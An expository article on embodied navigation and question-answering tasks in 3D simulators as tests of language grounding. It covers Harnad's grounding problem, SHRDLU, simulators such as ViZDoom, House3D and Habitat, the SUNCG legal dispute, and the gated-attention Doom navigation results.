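# Embodied navigation and question answering in 3D simulators as tests of language grounding

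## What is language grounding, and why test it inside a simulated world?

Embodied navigation and embodied question answering are tests in which artificial intelligence researchers place a program inside a simulated three-dimensional space, such as a video-game room or a furnished house. In a navigation test, the program receives an instruction ("Go to the green torch") and has to reach the right object. In a question answering test, it receives a question ("What color is the car?") and has to move around until it can answer. "Embodied" means that the program has a position in the space and sees only what a person standing there would see. In 2017, several groups built such tests to find out whether a program could learn to connect words with what it saw and did. Among them were researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, at DeepMind in London, and at Georgia Tech together with Facebook AI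 Research.

### Grounding and Harnad's problem

Grounding links words to the things, properties and actions they refer to, through perception and behaviour. *Gated-Attention Architectures for Task-Oriented Language Grounding* (Chaplot, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2017) trains a program to follow instructions in rooms based on the shooting game Doom. At the start of training, "green" and "torch" are arbitrary codes to the program. If training grounds them, the program, when told to go to the green torch, will pass by a red torch and a green pillar and walk to the green torch, wherever it stands. Memorising one picture per phrase does not work, because the same phrase has different targets in different rooms. For example, "Go to the red object" may refer to a red keycard in one attempt and a red torch in the next.

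Some writers use "grounding" more broadly. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) ties the meaning of many words to people's experience of the world, including every sense and even muscle memory. By that standard, a simulated torch captures only part of what "torch" means, because it has no heat or weight. Yu, Zhang and Xu (2018), in *Interactive Grounded Language Acquisition and Generalization in a 2D World*, required only that words pick out their referents, and accepted that words learned in their simulated maze might have meanings that hold only there. A simulator can test grounding in this narrower sense.

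In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), the standard statement of the underlying puzzle, the psychologist Stevan Harnad asked how the symbols inside a computer could mean anything to the computer itself, and not just to the people who read its output. The symbolic AI of the time applied rules that rearranged tokens according to their shape, and such rules can run with nothing in the machine that connects "horse" to horses. Harnad compared this to learning Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, where every entry explains unfamiliar strings with other unfamiliar strings. A person who already speaks another language might manage it, as codebreakers do with ancient scripts, by drawing on that language and their knowledge of the world. A person with no first language could never learn it this way, and Harnad thought a purely symbolic program was in that position.

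Defenders of symbolic AI answered that we need only connect the symbols to the world in the right way. Harnad replied that this assumes what it has to explain, because picking out the right objects is most of the problem. He proposed working from the bottom up. A system first learns to sort its sensory input into categories, for instance by telling horses from mules and donkeys, and the names of those categories become its elementary symbols. The system can then learn other words by combining these symbols. Someone who can recognise horses and stripes, and who learns that a zebra is a horse with stripes, can identify a zebra on first sight. Harnad suggested that neural networks could learn the categories.

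Harnad also proposed a behavioural test of whether the system can discriminate, identify and describe the things its symbols refer to. He wrote that passing it would not guarantee that the system had captured subjective meaning. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) separates Harnad's question from the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room argument of 1980, which Harnad used as an example. Searle argued about whether a computer could understand anything, while Harnad asked how its symbols could have meaning, whether or not it understands, and expected that question to have an answer. The 2017 tests bear on Harnad's question far more directly than on Searle's.

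### SHRDLU: every meaning written by hand

Almost twenty years before Harnad's article, Terry Winograd wrote SHRDLU at MIT, a program that followed English commands in a simulated world. He described it in a report, *Procedures as a Representation for Data in a Computer Program for Understanding Natural Language* (1971), and in a 1972 book. Its world was a table with toy blocks, pyramids, a box and a robot arm, all drawn on a screen, and the user typed commands and questions. When told to pick up a big red block, SHRDLU first moved a green one off it. When told to grasp "the pyramid" in a scene with three pyramids, it replied that it did not understand which one the user meant. It could also answer questions about what it had done earlier and why.

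Winograd (1974), in *Five Lectures on Artificial Intelligence*, explained how the words connected to the blocks. A database held statements such as "B1 is a block" and "the colour of B1 is red", in a formal notation. The dictionary entry for "cube" told the program to look for a block with equal dimensions. For the phrase "a red cube which supports a pyramid", the program put together a search with five conditions:

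1. find an object that the database lists as a block;
2. check that its colour is red;
3. check that its dimensions are equal;
4. find an object that the database lists as a pyramid;
5. check that the block supports the pyramid.

If a condition failed, the search backed up and tried another object. The database held the colour, shape, size and location of every object from the start, so the program never had to perceive anything. Winograd had supplied both the English word "red" and the database token RED that it mapped to. *Machines of Meaning* (2024) notes that in classical AI generally, the system's designer does all the grounding.

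SHRDLU did accept new words. A user told it that a "steeple" is a stack of two green cubes and a pyramid, and on request it built one. Like Harnad's "zebra", the word was defined from older words, but SHRDLU's older words had no basis in perception. Hermann, Hill and colleagues (2017), in *Grounded Language Learning in a Simulated 3D World*, raised the more practical objection that somebody had to write out the grammar and the meaning of each word in advance. They judged such rule-based systems too brittle to scale up to ordinary language. They also said that SHRDLU could not learn new concepts, which is a little too strong, given the steeple. But it could learn them only by recombining old ones, and Winograd himself listed whole areas of language, such as hypothetical statements, that the program did not attempt to handle.

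Learning from pixels was meant to remove the need for a hand-written dictionary. The programs of Chaplot and colleagues and of Hermann and colleagues received an image and a string of words, but no list of objects. In Yu and colleagues' maze, every word began as a token with no more meaning than any other. Any connection between "green" and green things after training must therefore have been learned. This directly addresses the complaint about hand labour and partly addresses Harnad's problem, since a neural network links sensory input to names, roughly as he suggested. The vocabularies were small, though, with 59 instruction words in Hermann and colleagues' first experiment and 185 in the maze.

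### How an agent learns in such a world

An *agent* is a program that receives observations and chooses actions, one step at a time. In Chaplot and colleagues' Doom rooms, the *observation* at each step is an image from the agent's own position. The agent also has an instruction, which stays the same throughout. The *actions* are turn left, turn right and move forward. The *reward* is a number from the environment that is positive if the agent reaches the correct object and negative if it reaches any other. An *episode* is one attempt at the task, and here it ends when the agent reaches any object or after 30 steps. The *policy* is the learned rule that maps what the agent has seen and been told to its next action. Chaplot and colleagues write it as π(a_t | s_t), the probability of taking action a at step t given s_t, which consists of the current image and the instruction.

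If the current image showed everything that mattered, that formula would be enough. A first-person view leaves out whatever is behind the agent or behind a wall. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, gives the more general form, in which the agent keeps an internal state z and updates it after every step:

z_{t+1} = SU(z_t, a_t, o_{t+1})

Here o_{t+1} is the new observation, SU is the update rule, and the policy acts on z instead of on the image alone. An agent that has glimpsed the torch can therefore use that information after turning away. Chaplot and colleagues gave their reinforcement learner a memory component for this reason.

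In *reinforcement learning*, an agent tries actions and collects rewards without being told which action is right, and training adjusts its policy to make choices that led to more reward more likely. Hermann and colleagues' agent maximises the expected value of Σ λ^t r_t, the sum of the rewards r_t at each step with later ones scaled down by a factor λ between 0 and 1. With λ at 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives after 100 steps counts for about 0.37, so the agent does better by getting there quickly. But the rewards carry little information. *Embodied Question Answering* (Das, Datta and colleagues, 2017) gives the example "How many rooms contain chairs?" The agent has to visit the rooms, recognise the chairs, keep a count and stop, which may take hundreds of actions, and then it finds out only whether its number was correct, not whether a mistake came from misreading the question, missing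 a chair or taking a wrong turn.

In *imitation learning*, the agent copies an expert instead of learning by trial and error. Chaplot and colleagues' expert was a short routine that read the positions of the agent and the target from the game engine, turned the agent to face the target, and walked it forward, correcting the heading when it drifted by more than the smallest possible turn. Behavioural cloning, the simplest method, trains the agent to reproduce the expert's actions in situations from the expert's own runs. Another method, DAgger, lets the learner act and then asks the expert what it should have done. This helps because a learner's mistakes take it to places where the expert never goes. Das and colleagues trained their agent first on shortest paths to the target and then by reward. Experts like these already know where the target is and head straight for it, so they never demonstrate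 how to search.

### What a first-person world adds to captions and still images

By 2017 neural networks could already caption photographs and answer questions about them, and both tasks link words to images. Das and colleagues say their task differs in control, because a photograph shows a view somebody else has chosen, while their agent has to move to find the view it needs. The agent starts at a random place in a house, quite possibly in a room with no car in it. To answer "What color is the car?", it must first work out that cars tend to be in garages and find its way to one, using the word "car" to guide its search before it can see a car to match the word to.

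Some questions also require memory. To answer "How many bedrooms in the house?", the agent may have to visit every room and keep a running count. To judge whether one object is closer to a second than to a third, it may have to remember their positions if the three never appear in view together.

When an agent can act, knowing a word also includes knowing what to do in response to it. Das and colleagues ground a question in a sequence of actions, so part of what "garage" means to the agent is to head for the outside of the house. Hermann and colleagues criticize captioning systems for learning from fixed datasets without tying words to actions or to a scene that changes as the viewer moves.

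Das and colleagues also noted that models trained on images and text often rely on regularities in the data, and give plausible answers while attending to the wrong part of the picture. Requiring an agent to walk to the object should make this harder, but an agent can still go all the way to the garage and answer with the most common car colour. The extra demands of the task also make scores harder to interpret. When a captioning system gets a word wrong, the cause is in how it handles images and language, whereas an embodied agent that can recognise a car may still fail a question about one because it got stuck in a doorway.

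### Why researchers simulate

A physical robot in a real house would face the same demands. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, describe the same loop for robots, in which each movement affects what the sensors pick up next. The reasons for using a simulator instead are mostly practical.

A simulator lets researchers know the correct answer exactly. The software that draws the house also stores what each object is and where it stands, so Das and colleagues could compute the answers to their questions from those labels, without a human judge. SHRDLU consulted a similar database, but researchers now reserve it for training and marking, and the agent under test gets only pixels and words.

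A simulator also lets researchers control what appears. For the instruction "pick the pink striped ladder", Hermann and colleagues describe a layout that also contains an all-pink ladder, a pink striped chair and a blue striped hairbrush. Each wrong object fits part of the phrase. An agent that had learned only "ladder" would have two candidates and be right half the time, and one that had learned only "pink" or only "striped" would have three. Arranging such near misses for every phrase would be hard with photographs. Das and colleagues similarly balanced the answers to their questions to discourage guessing.

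Simulation also makes it easier to run the many episodes that training requires. Hermann and colleagues' agent needed thousands of episodes before it showed any sign of learning words, and some of their training runs went into the millions. At a minute per episode, a physical robot running nonstop would take almost two years to complete a million. Simulated agents can run in parallel, and an untrained one can hit walls without damaging anything. Das and colleagues write that a simulated house removes concerns about safety, privacy and expense.

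Tests in a simulator are also repeatable. A researcher can restore the same room, starting position and question for every agent, so a gap between two scores does not come from a moved chair or a change in the light. The drawback is that the designer chooses every object and every sentence. Chaplot and colleagues' agents, for example, only received instructions from a list of 70 that the researchers had drawn up by hand.

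## What do ViZDoom, House3D and later simulators let a researcher control?

A simulator for these tests combines a set of scenes, a renderer that draws what the agent would see, and rules for what happens when the agent bumps into or handles something. Some simulators let the researcher place every object, which suits tests that need objects differing in only one way, such as a pink striped chair beside a pink striped ladder. Others come with thousands of ready-made houses, which suit tests of whether an agent can cope with a place it has never seen.

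### Rooms built in game engines

ViZDoom, which researchers in Poznań released in 2016, connects a learning program to the engine of the 1993 shooting game Doom. The program receives the screen image and sends back key presses. The researcher draws the level in an editor and writes a script that places the objects and assigns rewards. Chaplot and colleagues built their instruction task in ViZDoom. DeepMind Lab, also from 2016, works similarly with the engine of Quake III Arena, and Hermann and colleagues used it for their rooms.

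These engines give the researcher nearly complete control but limited realism. Khetarpal, Chandar and colleagues (2018), in *Environments for Lifelong Reinforcement Learning*, describe both as stylised labyrinths that lack a natural layout, appearance and objects. Doom also draws items such as torches as flat pictures that always face the viewer. A torch therefore looks the same from every side, and an agent can learn to find one without learning that objects look different from behind.

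### House3D and its 45,622 houses

In *Building Generalizable Agents with a Realistic and Rich 3D Environment*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2018) argued that changing colours, textures or maze layouts still leaves scenes that look much alike, whereas a person recognises the kitchen in a friend's house even when its design is new to them. Their simulator, House3D, therefore uses SUNCG, a collection of 45,622 home layouts that Princeton researchers had assembled to study 3D scene recognition. The layouts range from single-room studios to houses with several floors, and average 8.9 rooms with about 14 objects in each.

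At each step House3D can give the agent three kinds of image:

- an ordinary colour picture;
- a depth map, which gives the distance to the surface at each pixel;
- a segmentation mask, which gives the category of the object at each pixel.

The researcher also gets the position, size and type of every room and object, and can compute maps and shortest routes from them. The renderer draws about 1,800 small frames a second on one 2018-era graphics card running several houses at once, so rendering a million 100-step episodes would take roughly 15 hours, not counting the learning.

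House3D's physics is limited. The agent stops when it hits a wall or a piece of furniture, walks freely through doors, and cannot pick anything up. Wu and colleagues say that researchers can add more complex rules, and their own comparison of simulators marks House3D, but not AI2-THOR, as "customizable". Khetarpal and colleagues, however, point out that once a researcher has picked a layout, there is no way to make it harder, for instance by adding obstacles. A researcher testing grounding must also use whatever sofas and lamps the house contains, and cannot easily put a red one next to a green one.

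The houses are also less varied than their number suggests. SUNCG's 5.7 million objects are copies of only 2,644 models, an average of more than 2,000 copies per model. Two hundred average houses hold about 25,000 objects, so a new house probably contains many sofas and beds that the agent has already seen in training, and differs mostly in how they are arranged.

Other groups built HoME and MINOS on the same data. According to Khetarpal and colleagues, HoME added sound, gravity and ordinary-language descriptions of objects, and let researchers add or remove objects. MINOS let them change materials and remove categories of clutter.

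### Objects that respond, and scans of real buildings

AI2-THOR, from the Allen Institute for AI, has rooms that artists modelled by hand. An agent can open a fridge, pick up a mug or switch on a lamp, so researchers can test words such as "open" as well as the names of things. It had few rooms, and Khetarpal and colleagues counted only 32 single rooms in 2018. In 2022 the same institute released ProcTHOR, a program that lays out whole houses and furnishes them with AI2-THOR's objects. The researcher controls the rules for generating houses and can produce as many as the experiment needs.

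Habitat, released by Facebook's AI researchers in 2019, mostly takes its scenes from real buildings. A camera records a building from many positions, and software joins the images into one textured surface. The early scans came from Matterport3D, a set of 90 buildings. In 2021 Facebook AI and the scanning company Matterport released 1,000 more for use in Habitat. The paper on the new set, *Habitat-Matterport 3D Dataset (HM3D)*, reports 112,500 square metres of navigable area in homes, shops and other private interiors.

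A scan shows real furniture where people left it, but it is the hardest kind of scene to alter. A mug and the table under it are part of the same surface, so a researcher can't move the mug. Scans also have visual faults. *Embodied Question Answering in Photorealistic Environments* (2018), which moved the question answering task of Das and colleagues into Matterport3D, shows warped flat surfaces, large colour errors and false textures where something reflected the light. An agent that understands the word "mirror" may therefore fail a question about one because the scan is faulty.

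| Simulator | Source of scenes | Realism | Number of scenes | Actions | Physical interaction | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViZDoom | Levels that researchers build for the Doom engine | Low, with flat pictures for many objects | No fixed set | Game controls: move, turn, shoot | Collisions, doors, collecting items | Depth; object labels in later versions |
| DeepMind Lab | Levels that researchers script for the Quake III engine | Low | No fixed set | Game controls: move, look, jump, shoot | Collisions, collecting items | Depth |
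| House3D | SUNCG home layouts | Medium | 45,622 | Move and turn | Collisions only | Depth, object category of each pixel, room types, positions |
| AI2-THOR | Rooms modelled by hand | Medium to high | 32 at first, 120 later | Move, turn, pick up, open, switch on | Objects move, open and change state | Depth, object category of each pixel, object states |
| ProcTHOR | Houses generated by a program | Medium to high | 10,000 in the released set | As AI2-THOR | As AI2-THOR | As AI2-THOR |
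| Habitat | Mostly scans of real buildings | Photographic, with scanning faults | 90 (Matterport3D), 1,000 (HM3D) | Move and turn; robot arms in later versions | Collisions in scans; movable objects in hand-modelled rooms | Depth; object categories where annotators have marked the scan |

### RoomNav: does training in more houses help?

Wu and colleagues used House3D to test whether an agent trained in some houses could find its way in others. In their task, RoomNav, the agent starts at a random place and must go to a kitchen, living room, dining room, bedroom or bathroom. They chose 270 houses by hand, leaving out studios and badly connected layouts, and divided them into training sets of 20 and 200 houses and a test set of 50 that no agent saw in training.

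An episode succeeded only if the agent entered the right room and an object typical of that room, such as a bed for a bedroom, filled at least 4% of its view for two consecutive steps. The object rule was meant to exclude agents that wandered in by luck. An episode counted as a failure if the agent had not succeeded within 100 steps. In training, the agent earned 10 points for success, lost 0.3 for each collision and 0.1 for each step outside the target room, and gained or lost points as it moved nearer to the room or further away. Without the distance-based reward, the agent succeeded too rarely to learn from its successes. It did not receive this reward at test time.

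The researchers compared networks with a memory of the whole episode against simpler ones that saw only the last five frames. They also compared two ways of combining the instruction with the image. A gated network uses the instruction to strengthen or weaken image features, an idea they took from Chaplot and colleagues, among others. A plain network joins the list of numbers representing the instruction to the one representing the image.

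With 20 training houses, every agent did far worse in the test houses than in training. The drop was largest for agents that used colour images. Among these agents, the gated memory network beat its plain counterpart by a wide margin in training but did worse in the test houses, a sign that it had memorised the 20 training houses. The simpler networks without long-term memory also did better than the memory networks in training here, which makes sense if agents could succeed by remembering what to do in each spot.

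With 200 houses, success in training fell sharply, and the gap between training and test houses became much smaller. The drop in training success could shrink the gap by itself, but agents that received segmentation masks and depth also did much better in unseen houses than the same kinds of agent trained on 20. Wu and colleagues claim no such improvement for agents that received colour and depth. Memory networks now performed much better than the alternatives, and the researchers suggest that with so many houses an agent can no longer remember the right move for each place and has to learn to explore.

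The paper presents the comparison between 20 and 200 houses only as bar charts, so the size of the gain has no exact figure. The rates it does print, alongside the 200-house results, are for agents with masks and depth in the 50 unseen houses:

| Target room | Gated, with memory | Gated, without memory |
|---|---|---|
| All rooms | 35.8% | 29.7% |
| Dining room | 50.4% | 42.5% |
| Living room | 48.0% | 54.3% |
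| Kitchen | 37.9% | 31.6% |
| Bedroom | 33.5% | 27.6% |
| Bathroom | 21.2% | 17.4% |

Wu and colleagues suspect that bathrooms came last because they are small and hard to find in a big house, while living and dining rooms are large and well connected. If so, much of the variation between the words comes from floor plans rather than from how well the agent had learned each word.

The best agent still failed almost two times in three, even though it had a mask that perfectly labelled the category of every object in view, so it never had to learn what an oven looks like. It also received no language, because each instruction was one of five codes. RoomNav is therefore better evidence about generalising across houses than about grounding words, although it compares only two sizes of training set. Its results are good evidence that 20 houses are too few, and ProcTHOR follows the same reasoning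 by generating thousands of houses.

### The dispute over SUNCG

The houses came from Planner 5D, a Lithuanian company whose website lets people design rooms by dragging furniture onto a floor plan. The company sued Facebook and Princeton in June 2019. In its *Complaint for Copyright Infringement* (2020), filed after the judge dismissed the first version, the company alleged that Princeton researchers used special software to find the hidden addresses of its files, copied more than five gigabytes of them, and offered the result to other researchers as SUNCG. It also accused Facebook of making another copy in 2018 for a scene-recognition contest.

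The material almost certainly came from Planner 5D. Princeton researchers had written in a 2017 paper that their scenes were "downloaded from the Planner5D website". The numbers also fit the company's account of its site. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motions to Dismiss Copyright Claims* (2020), the company said the site had 2,600 objects and more than 45,000 public scenes at the time of the copying.

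The dispute was over whether anyone owned the data. Meta (formerly Facebook) and Princeton University argued in their *Defendants' Notice of Motion and Motion for Summary Judgment* (2023) that the objects merely reproduced real furniture, that the site's users had made the scenes, and that the website sent the supposedly secret files to those users. The judge partly agreed. According to Law360's *UAB "Planner5D" v. Meta Platforms, Inc. et al*, he found in October 2023 that a large portion of the data was not creative enough for copyright. But in March 2025, MLex's *US judge likely to deny summary judgment motions by Meta, Princeton* (2025) reported that he meant to let the copyright and trade secret claims go forward and to reject a request for an early ruling on fair use.

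The parties settled in confidence before the judge decided the remaining issues. On 13 May 2025 he signed Planner 5D, Meta and Princeton University's *Stipulation and [Proposed] Order of Dismissal* (2025), which permanently ended the case. The order does not specify what should happen to SUNCG, and no court has ruled on whether researchers may use it.

### Can anyone still repeat the early experiments?

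SUNCG can no longer simply be downloaded. According to a notice from about 2019 on the code page for *Fast and Flexible Indoor Scene Synthesis via Deep Convolutional Generative Models* (2018), a Brown University method for furnishing rooms automatically, the legal dispute had made the data unavailable. The trained models were withheld too, because they were derived from SUNCG. A GitHub user who reported that the data was offline was sent a link to a different Princeton page, for *Semantic Scene Completion from a Single Depth Image*, the 2017 paper that introduced SUNCG. In August 2026 that page still invited researchers to sign an agreement and email it to the SUNCG team, but it didn't indicate whether the team still granted requests.

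House3D is of little use without the SUNCG data, and Meta's instructions for it begin with setting up SUNCG. Das and colleagues' instructions for their question answering test, which the software directory Ecosyste.ms reproduces, offer the finished questions as a download but require both SUNCG and House3D to run the code. A group without a copy of the houses can therefore read the question about the car but cannot send an agent to look for it. Nor can it rerun RoomNav, check the unprinted figures for 20 and 200 houses, or test a newer agent in the same rooms.

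Replacement datasets exist, but scores on them come from a different test. *Embodied Question Answering in Photorealistic Environments* has 1,136 questions in 83 scanned environments, whose layouts and visual faults differ from SUNCG's. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Regarding Joint Discovery Letter Brief* (2024), Princeton refused to license SUNCG to Apple for commercial projects, and Apple then bought scenes from another supplier and made its own dataset, Hypersim. The Doom experiments were unaffected because ViZDoom never depended on SUNCG.

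### What newer work uses

Question answering research has largely moved to scans. Meta's 2024 *OpenEQA Dataset* takes its recorded tours from HM3D and from ScanNet, a collection of scanned rooms. Researchers can use Habitat to extract the colour images, depth and camera positions for the HM3D tours, or download the colour images without running a simulator. Recorded tours show every system under test the same views of real rooms, but the system can't choose where to look. Tasks that require an agent to open, carry or switch on objects need AI2-THOR, ProcTHOR or the hand-modelled rooms in later versions of Habitat.

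## How is a "go to the object" task built, and how does an agent learn it?

Chaplot and colleagues' Doom task is small enough to examine part by part. They released the environment and the agent's code, and several groups have since tested other agents in the same room, so the new scores can be compared fairly directly with the originals.

### The room and the instructions

Every instruction has the form "Go to the X". X can be a type of object (torch, pillar, keycard, skull key or armour), a colour (red, green, blue or yellow), a size (tall, short, largest or smallest), or a combination such as "tall green torch". The word "object" is used when the type does not matter, as in "Go to the red object". Chaplot and colleagues define an instruction as an action, attributes and an object, but the action is always "go to", so the task never tests verbs.

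The researchers' 70 instructions vary far less in wording than people's orders would. Sixteen descriptions appear in two word orders, such as "tall green torch" and "green tall torch", so there are only 54 different descriptions. The agent trains on 55 of the instructions and is tested on the other 15. The test instructions use only words the agent has seen in training, but they pair attributes with objects in new combinations.

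At the start of each episode, the program picks an instruction and places five objects in the room, only one of which fits the instruction. The agent has 30 steps to reach that object. According to Chaplot and colleagues' slides, the reward is +1 for the right object, −0.2 for a wrong one and 0 otherwise. An agent that walked to one of the five at random would average 0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.04, barely more than the 0 it would get by standing still. Wu and colleagues needed a bonus for getting closer to the target in RoomNav, but Chaplot and colleagues did not use one because they wanted a method that also works where nobody can measure the distance.

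The task has three layouts:

- Easy: the agent always starts in the same place, facing five objects in a row at fixed positions.
- Medium: the starting place is still fixed, and the objects stand at random positions within view.
- Hard: the agent and the objects all start at random positions, so the agent may have to turn round before it sees the target, or any object at all.

### From pixels and words to an action

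The agent's network takes in a picture and a sentence and outputs one of three actions. A convolutional network processes the picture, which is 300 pixels wide and 168 high, by sliding small pattern detectors over it. This produces 64 *feature maps*, which are grids of numbers, 17 cells wide and 8 high, that are high wherever a particular pattern occurs. A recurrent network processes the sentence one word at a time, updating a running summary after each, and ends with 256 numbers for the whole instruction.

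The network must then fuse the two. The usual way at the time was concatenation, which flattens the feature maps into one long list and puts the sentence's numbers at the end:

M_concat(x_I, x_L) = [vec(x_I); vec(x_L)]

Here x_I is the set of feature maps, x_L is the sentence summary, and vec means "write out as a list". The list has about 8,700 numbers from the image and 256 from the sentence. Each unit in the next layer multiplies every number by a weight and adds up the results. The sentence therefore raises or lowers the unit's total by the same amount whatever the image shows, so the word "green" cannot directly make green objects count for more. Later layers can produce that effect by combining many units, but the network has to learn how during training.

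*Gated attention*, which Chaplot and colleagues proposed, builds the effect in. A small layer turns the sentence summary into 64 numbers, one for each feature map, and a sigmoid function squeezes each of them into the range between 0 and 1. The network then multiplies every cell of a feature map by that map's number:

a_L = h(x_L)

M_GA(x_I, x_L) = M(a_L) ⊙ x_I

In these formulas, h is the small layer with its sigmoid, a_L is the list of 64 gates, M(a_L) copies each gate into every cell of a 17-by-8 grid, and ⊙ means multiplying cell by cell. A gate near 1 leaves a feature map almost unchanged, and a gate near 0 shrinks it almost to zero.

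Suppose there are only three feature maps, which detect green, red and pillars, and that the instruction is "Go to the green pillar". Training might have produced gates of 0.9 for green, 0.1 for red and 0.9 for pillar. If the agent can see a green torch, a red pillar and a green pillar, and each detector gives 1 where its feature is present and 0 elsewhere, the gated values are:

| Feature map | At the green torch | At the red pillar | At the green pillar |
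|---|---|---|---|
| Green (gate 0.9) | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Red (gate 0.1) | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Pillar (gate 0.9) | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Sum | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.8 |

The green pillar has the highest sum, but the gating step doesn't compute that sum. Each gate applies equally across its whole map, so the gating step doesn't tie "green" and "pillar" to the same object. If the green pillar is behind the agent, the green torch and the red pillar still add up to 1.9 across the picture, slightly more than a green pillar alone would give. A later layer has to check that both features are high in the same place. The layer after the gates can learn this check because it has a separate weight for every cell of every map, but it has to learn it separately for each part of the picture.

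The result then passes through the reinforcement learner's memory layer, and the network produces two outputs. One gives the probabilities of turning left, turning right and moving forward, and the other, the *value*, estimates how much reward the agent can expect from its current situation. Training compares this estimate with the reward the agent receives. Suppose the value was 0.3 and the agent touched the right object 20 steps later. After discounting at 0.99 per step, the reward was worth about 0.82, which is 0.52 more than expected, so training makes the actions that led there more likely. Touching a wrong object would have been worth about −0.16, so training would have made those actions less likely. Chaplot and colleagues used an algorithm called A3C, running 16 copies of the agent in parallel, each in its own episodes, and adding a small incentive to keep trying different actions.

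### The scores

Chaplot and colleagues tested each agent on trained instructions in newly arranged rooms and then on the held-out instructions. They also trained imitation learners with behavioural cloning and DAgger. The table gives the percentage of episodes in which the agent reached the right object, with trained instructions first and held-out ones second.

| Learning method | Fusion | Easy | Medium | Hard |
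|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | Concatenation | 86 / 71 | 23 / 15 | 20 / 15 |
| Behavioural cloning | Gated | 97 / 81 | 30 / 23 | 36 / 29 |
| DAgger | Concatenation | 92 / 73 | 45 / 23 | 19 / 13 |
| DAgger | Gated | 94 / 85 | 55 / 40 | 29 / 30 |
| Reinforcement learning | Concatenation | 100 / 80 | 80 / 54 | 24 / 12 |
| Reinforcement learning | Gated | 100 / 81 | 89 / 75 | 83 / 73 |

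An agent that always walks to one of the five objects, chosen at random, succeeds 20% of the time. *Embodied Multimodal Multitask Learning* (Chaplot, Lee and colleagues, 2019) reports similar rates in a version of the same room for agents missing one input. An agent that received the text but no image reached the right object in 20% of episodes, and one that received the image but no text did so in 15% to 21%.

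Each score in the table comes from only 100 episodes. In most tests of that length, an agent that guesses correctly 20% of the time would score between about 12% and 28%, so the concatenation agent's 24% and 12% in the hard layout are not clearly different from guessing. The gated agent's 83% and 73% are far above it. The 10-point gap between those two scores could well be chance, because the sampling error on the difference is about 6 points. The drop from 100% to 81% in the easy layout is too large to be chance, and since walking to the object is trivial there, the loss must come from the new phrases.

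Gating made no difference to the reinforcement learner in the easy layout, but its advantage grew as positions became less predictable. This fits the account above, since even a network that combines words and image poorly can learn what to do for each of five fixed positions. The gated network has slightly fewer parameters than the concatenation network (3.39 million against 3.44 million), so size does not explain its advantage. Concatenation can still work in other settings. Hermann and colleagues' agent used it and learned words in DeepMind's 3D rooms, with extra prediction tasks to speed up training.

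As far as the table shows, these scores also come from one training run per agent, and a rerun scored lower. In *ACTRCE*, Chan, Wu and colleagues (2019) retrained the gated agent with the published code and settings. In the hard layout, it scored 9% after 16 million frames. After 150 million, it reached 73% on trained instructions and 71% on held-out ones, averaged over two runs. They attributed the shortfall to their limited computing budget. In both cases the agent does well above chance, but it needs a very large amount of practice to learn to walk to the right object.

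### Why copying an expert failed in the hard layout

The expert that the imitation learners copied always knew where the target was, which causes a problem in the hard layout. Suppose the agent starts facing a bare wall and the instruction is "Go to the green torch". The torch is behind it, to the left in some episodes and to the right in others, and the expert turns toward it each time. The learner gets the same picture and the same words in both cases, so the best it can do is turn left half the time and right half the time.

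*Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (2020) proves in general that a learner copying a teacher with hidden information averages the teacher's actions over whatever the learner cannot see. To avoid this, the learner copies the teacher only where it can predict the teacher's action from its own observations, and learns from reward elsewhere.

An agent that can't see its target should keep turning in one direction until it can. Chaplot and colleagues describe an episode in which their reinforcement learner turns about 300 degrees before it finds the short green torch. The expert's runs contain no such turns for an imitation learner to copy.

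In the medium layout all five objects are in view at the start, so hidden information does not explain why behavioural cloning with gating fell from 97% to 30% there. Chaplot and colleagues attribute the weak results in the medium and hard layouts to a need for exploration. Another likely cause is that the learner drifted into situations that the expert's runs did not cover. DAgger, which is meant to correct this, raised the medium score to 55%. It did not help in the hard layout, as one would expect if the expert's advice depends on something the learner cannot see.

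The comparison also does not isolate the effect of the learning method. Only the reinforcement learner had a memory layer, so the imitation learners could not remember which way they had been turning. The expert's routine also had no step for going around a wrong object in the way.

### What the heat maps show

Chaplot and colleagues plotted the 64 gates for each instruction as a row of coloured cells. Gate 36 is high for instructions that mention a pillar, gate 18 for armour and gate 8 for skull keys. No gate is high for every instruction that uses the word "object", which suggests that the network does not treat "object" as the name of a particular type of object. Instructions held out of training produce the same patterns as those used in training. When the researchers reduced the 64 gate values to two dimensions and plotted them, instructions with the same colour word appeared near each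 other.

The heat maps are good evidence that the sentence half of the network groups phrases by colour and type, and that it reuses the same gates for phrases that were not in its training. But the gates depend only on the words, so the heat maps would look the same if the agent were facing a blank wall. They cannot show that feature map 36 responds to pillars in the picture. Testing that would require looking at the feature map itself, or switching off gate 36 and seeing whether the agent stops finding pillars. The heat maps also don't show whether the agent checks that one object is both green and a pillar, since that happens after the gates.

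Chaplot, Lee and colleagues found that in their later agent, the feature map for "red" was active over red objects, even though the network was trained without labels for where those objects were. However, their network had exactly one map for each word in the vocabulary, a constraint that made this result more likely and that the 2017 network did not have.

### Later methods in the same room

Sinha and colleagues (2018), in *Attention Based Natural Language Grounding by Navigating Virtual Environment*, replaced only the agent's fusion step. Their network turns the sentence into five lists of weights. For each list, it takes the weighted sum of all the feature maps at each position, which gives five new maps. A list with weights of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.9 would directly produce the bottom row of the example table. The green pillar already stands out in that row, which leaves much less for the later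 layers to compute.

On trained instructions, this method scored at most 3 points higher than gating. On held-out instructions, it scored 95%, 90% and 83% in the easy, medium and hard layouts, while gating scored 81%, 75% and 73%. Gains this large in all three layouts are unlikely to be chance. Sinha and colleagues' figures for the two older methods match the 2017 table exactly, so they probably copied them instead of training those agents again.

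Chaplot, Lee and colleagues added a similar step to their agent. After gating, the agent sums the maps at each position to get a single map of where the relevant things are. They trained it on instructions and questions together, then tested it on instructions containing a word that had appeared only in questions during training. It reached the right object in 82% to 96% of episodes, depending on the layout and on whether training included extra labels. This test is much harder than recombining familiar instruction words, and the 2017 gating method scored between 18% and 35% on it. Without the added step, the new agent fell to 20% in the easy layout.

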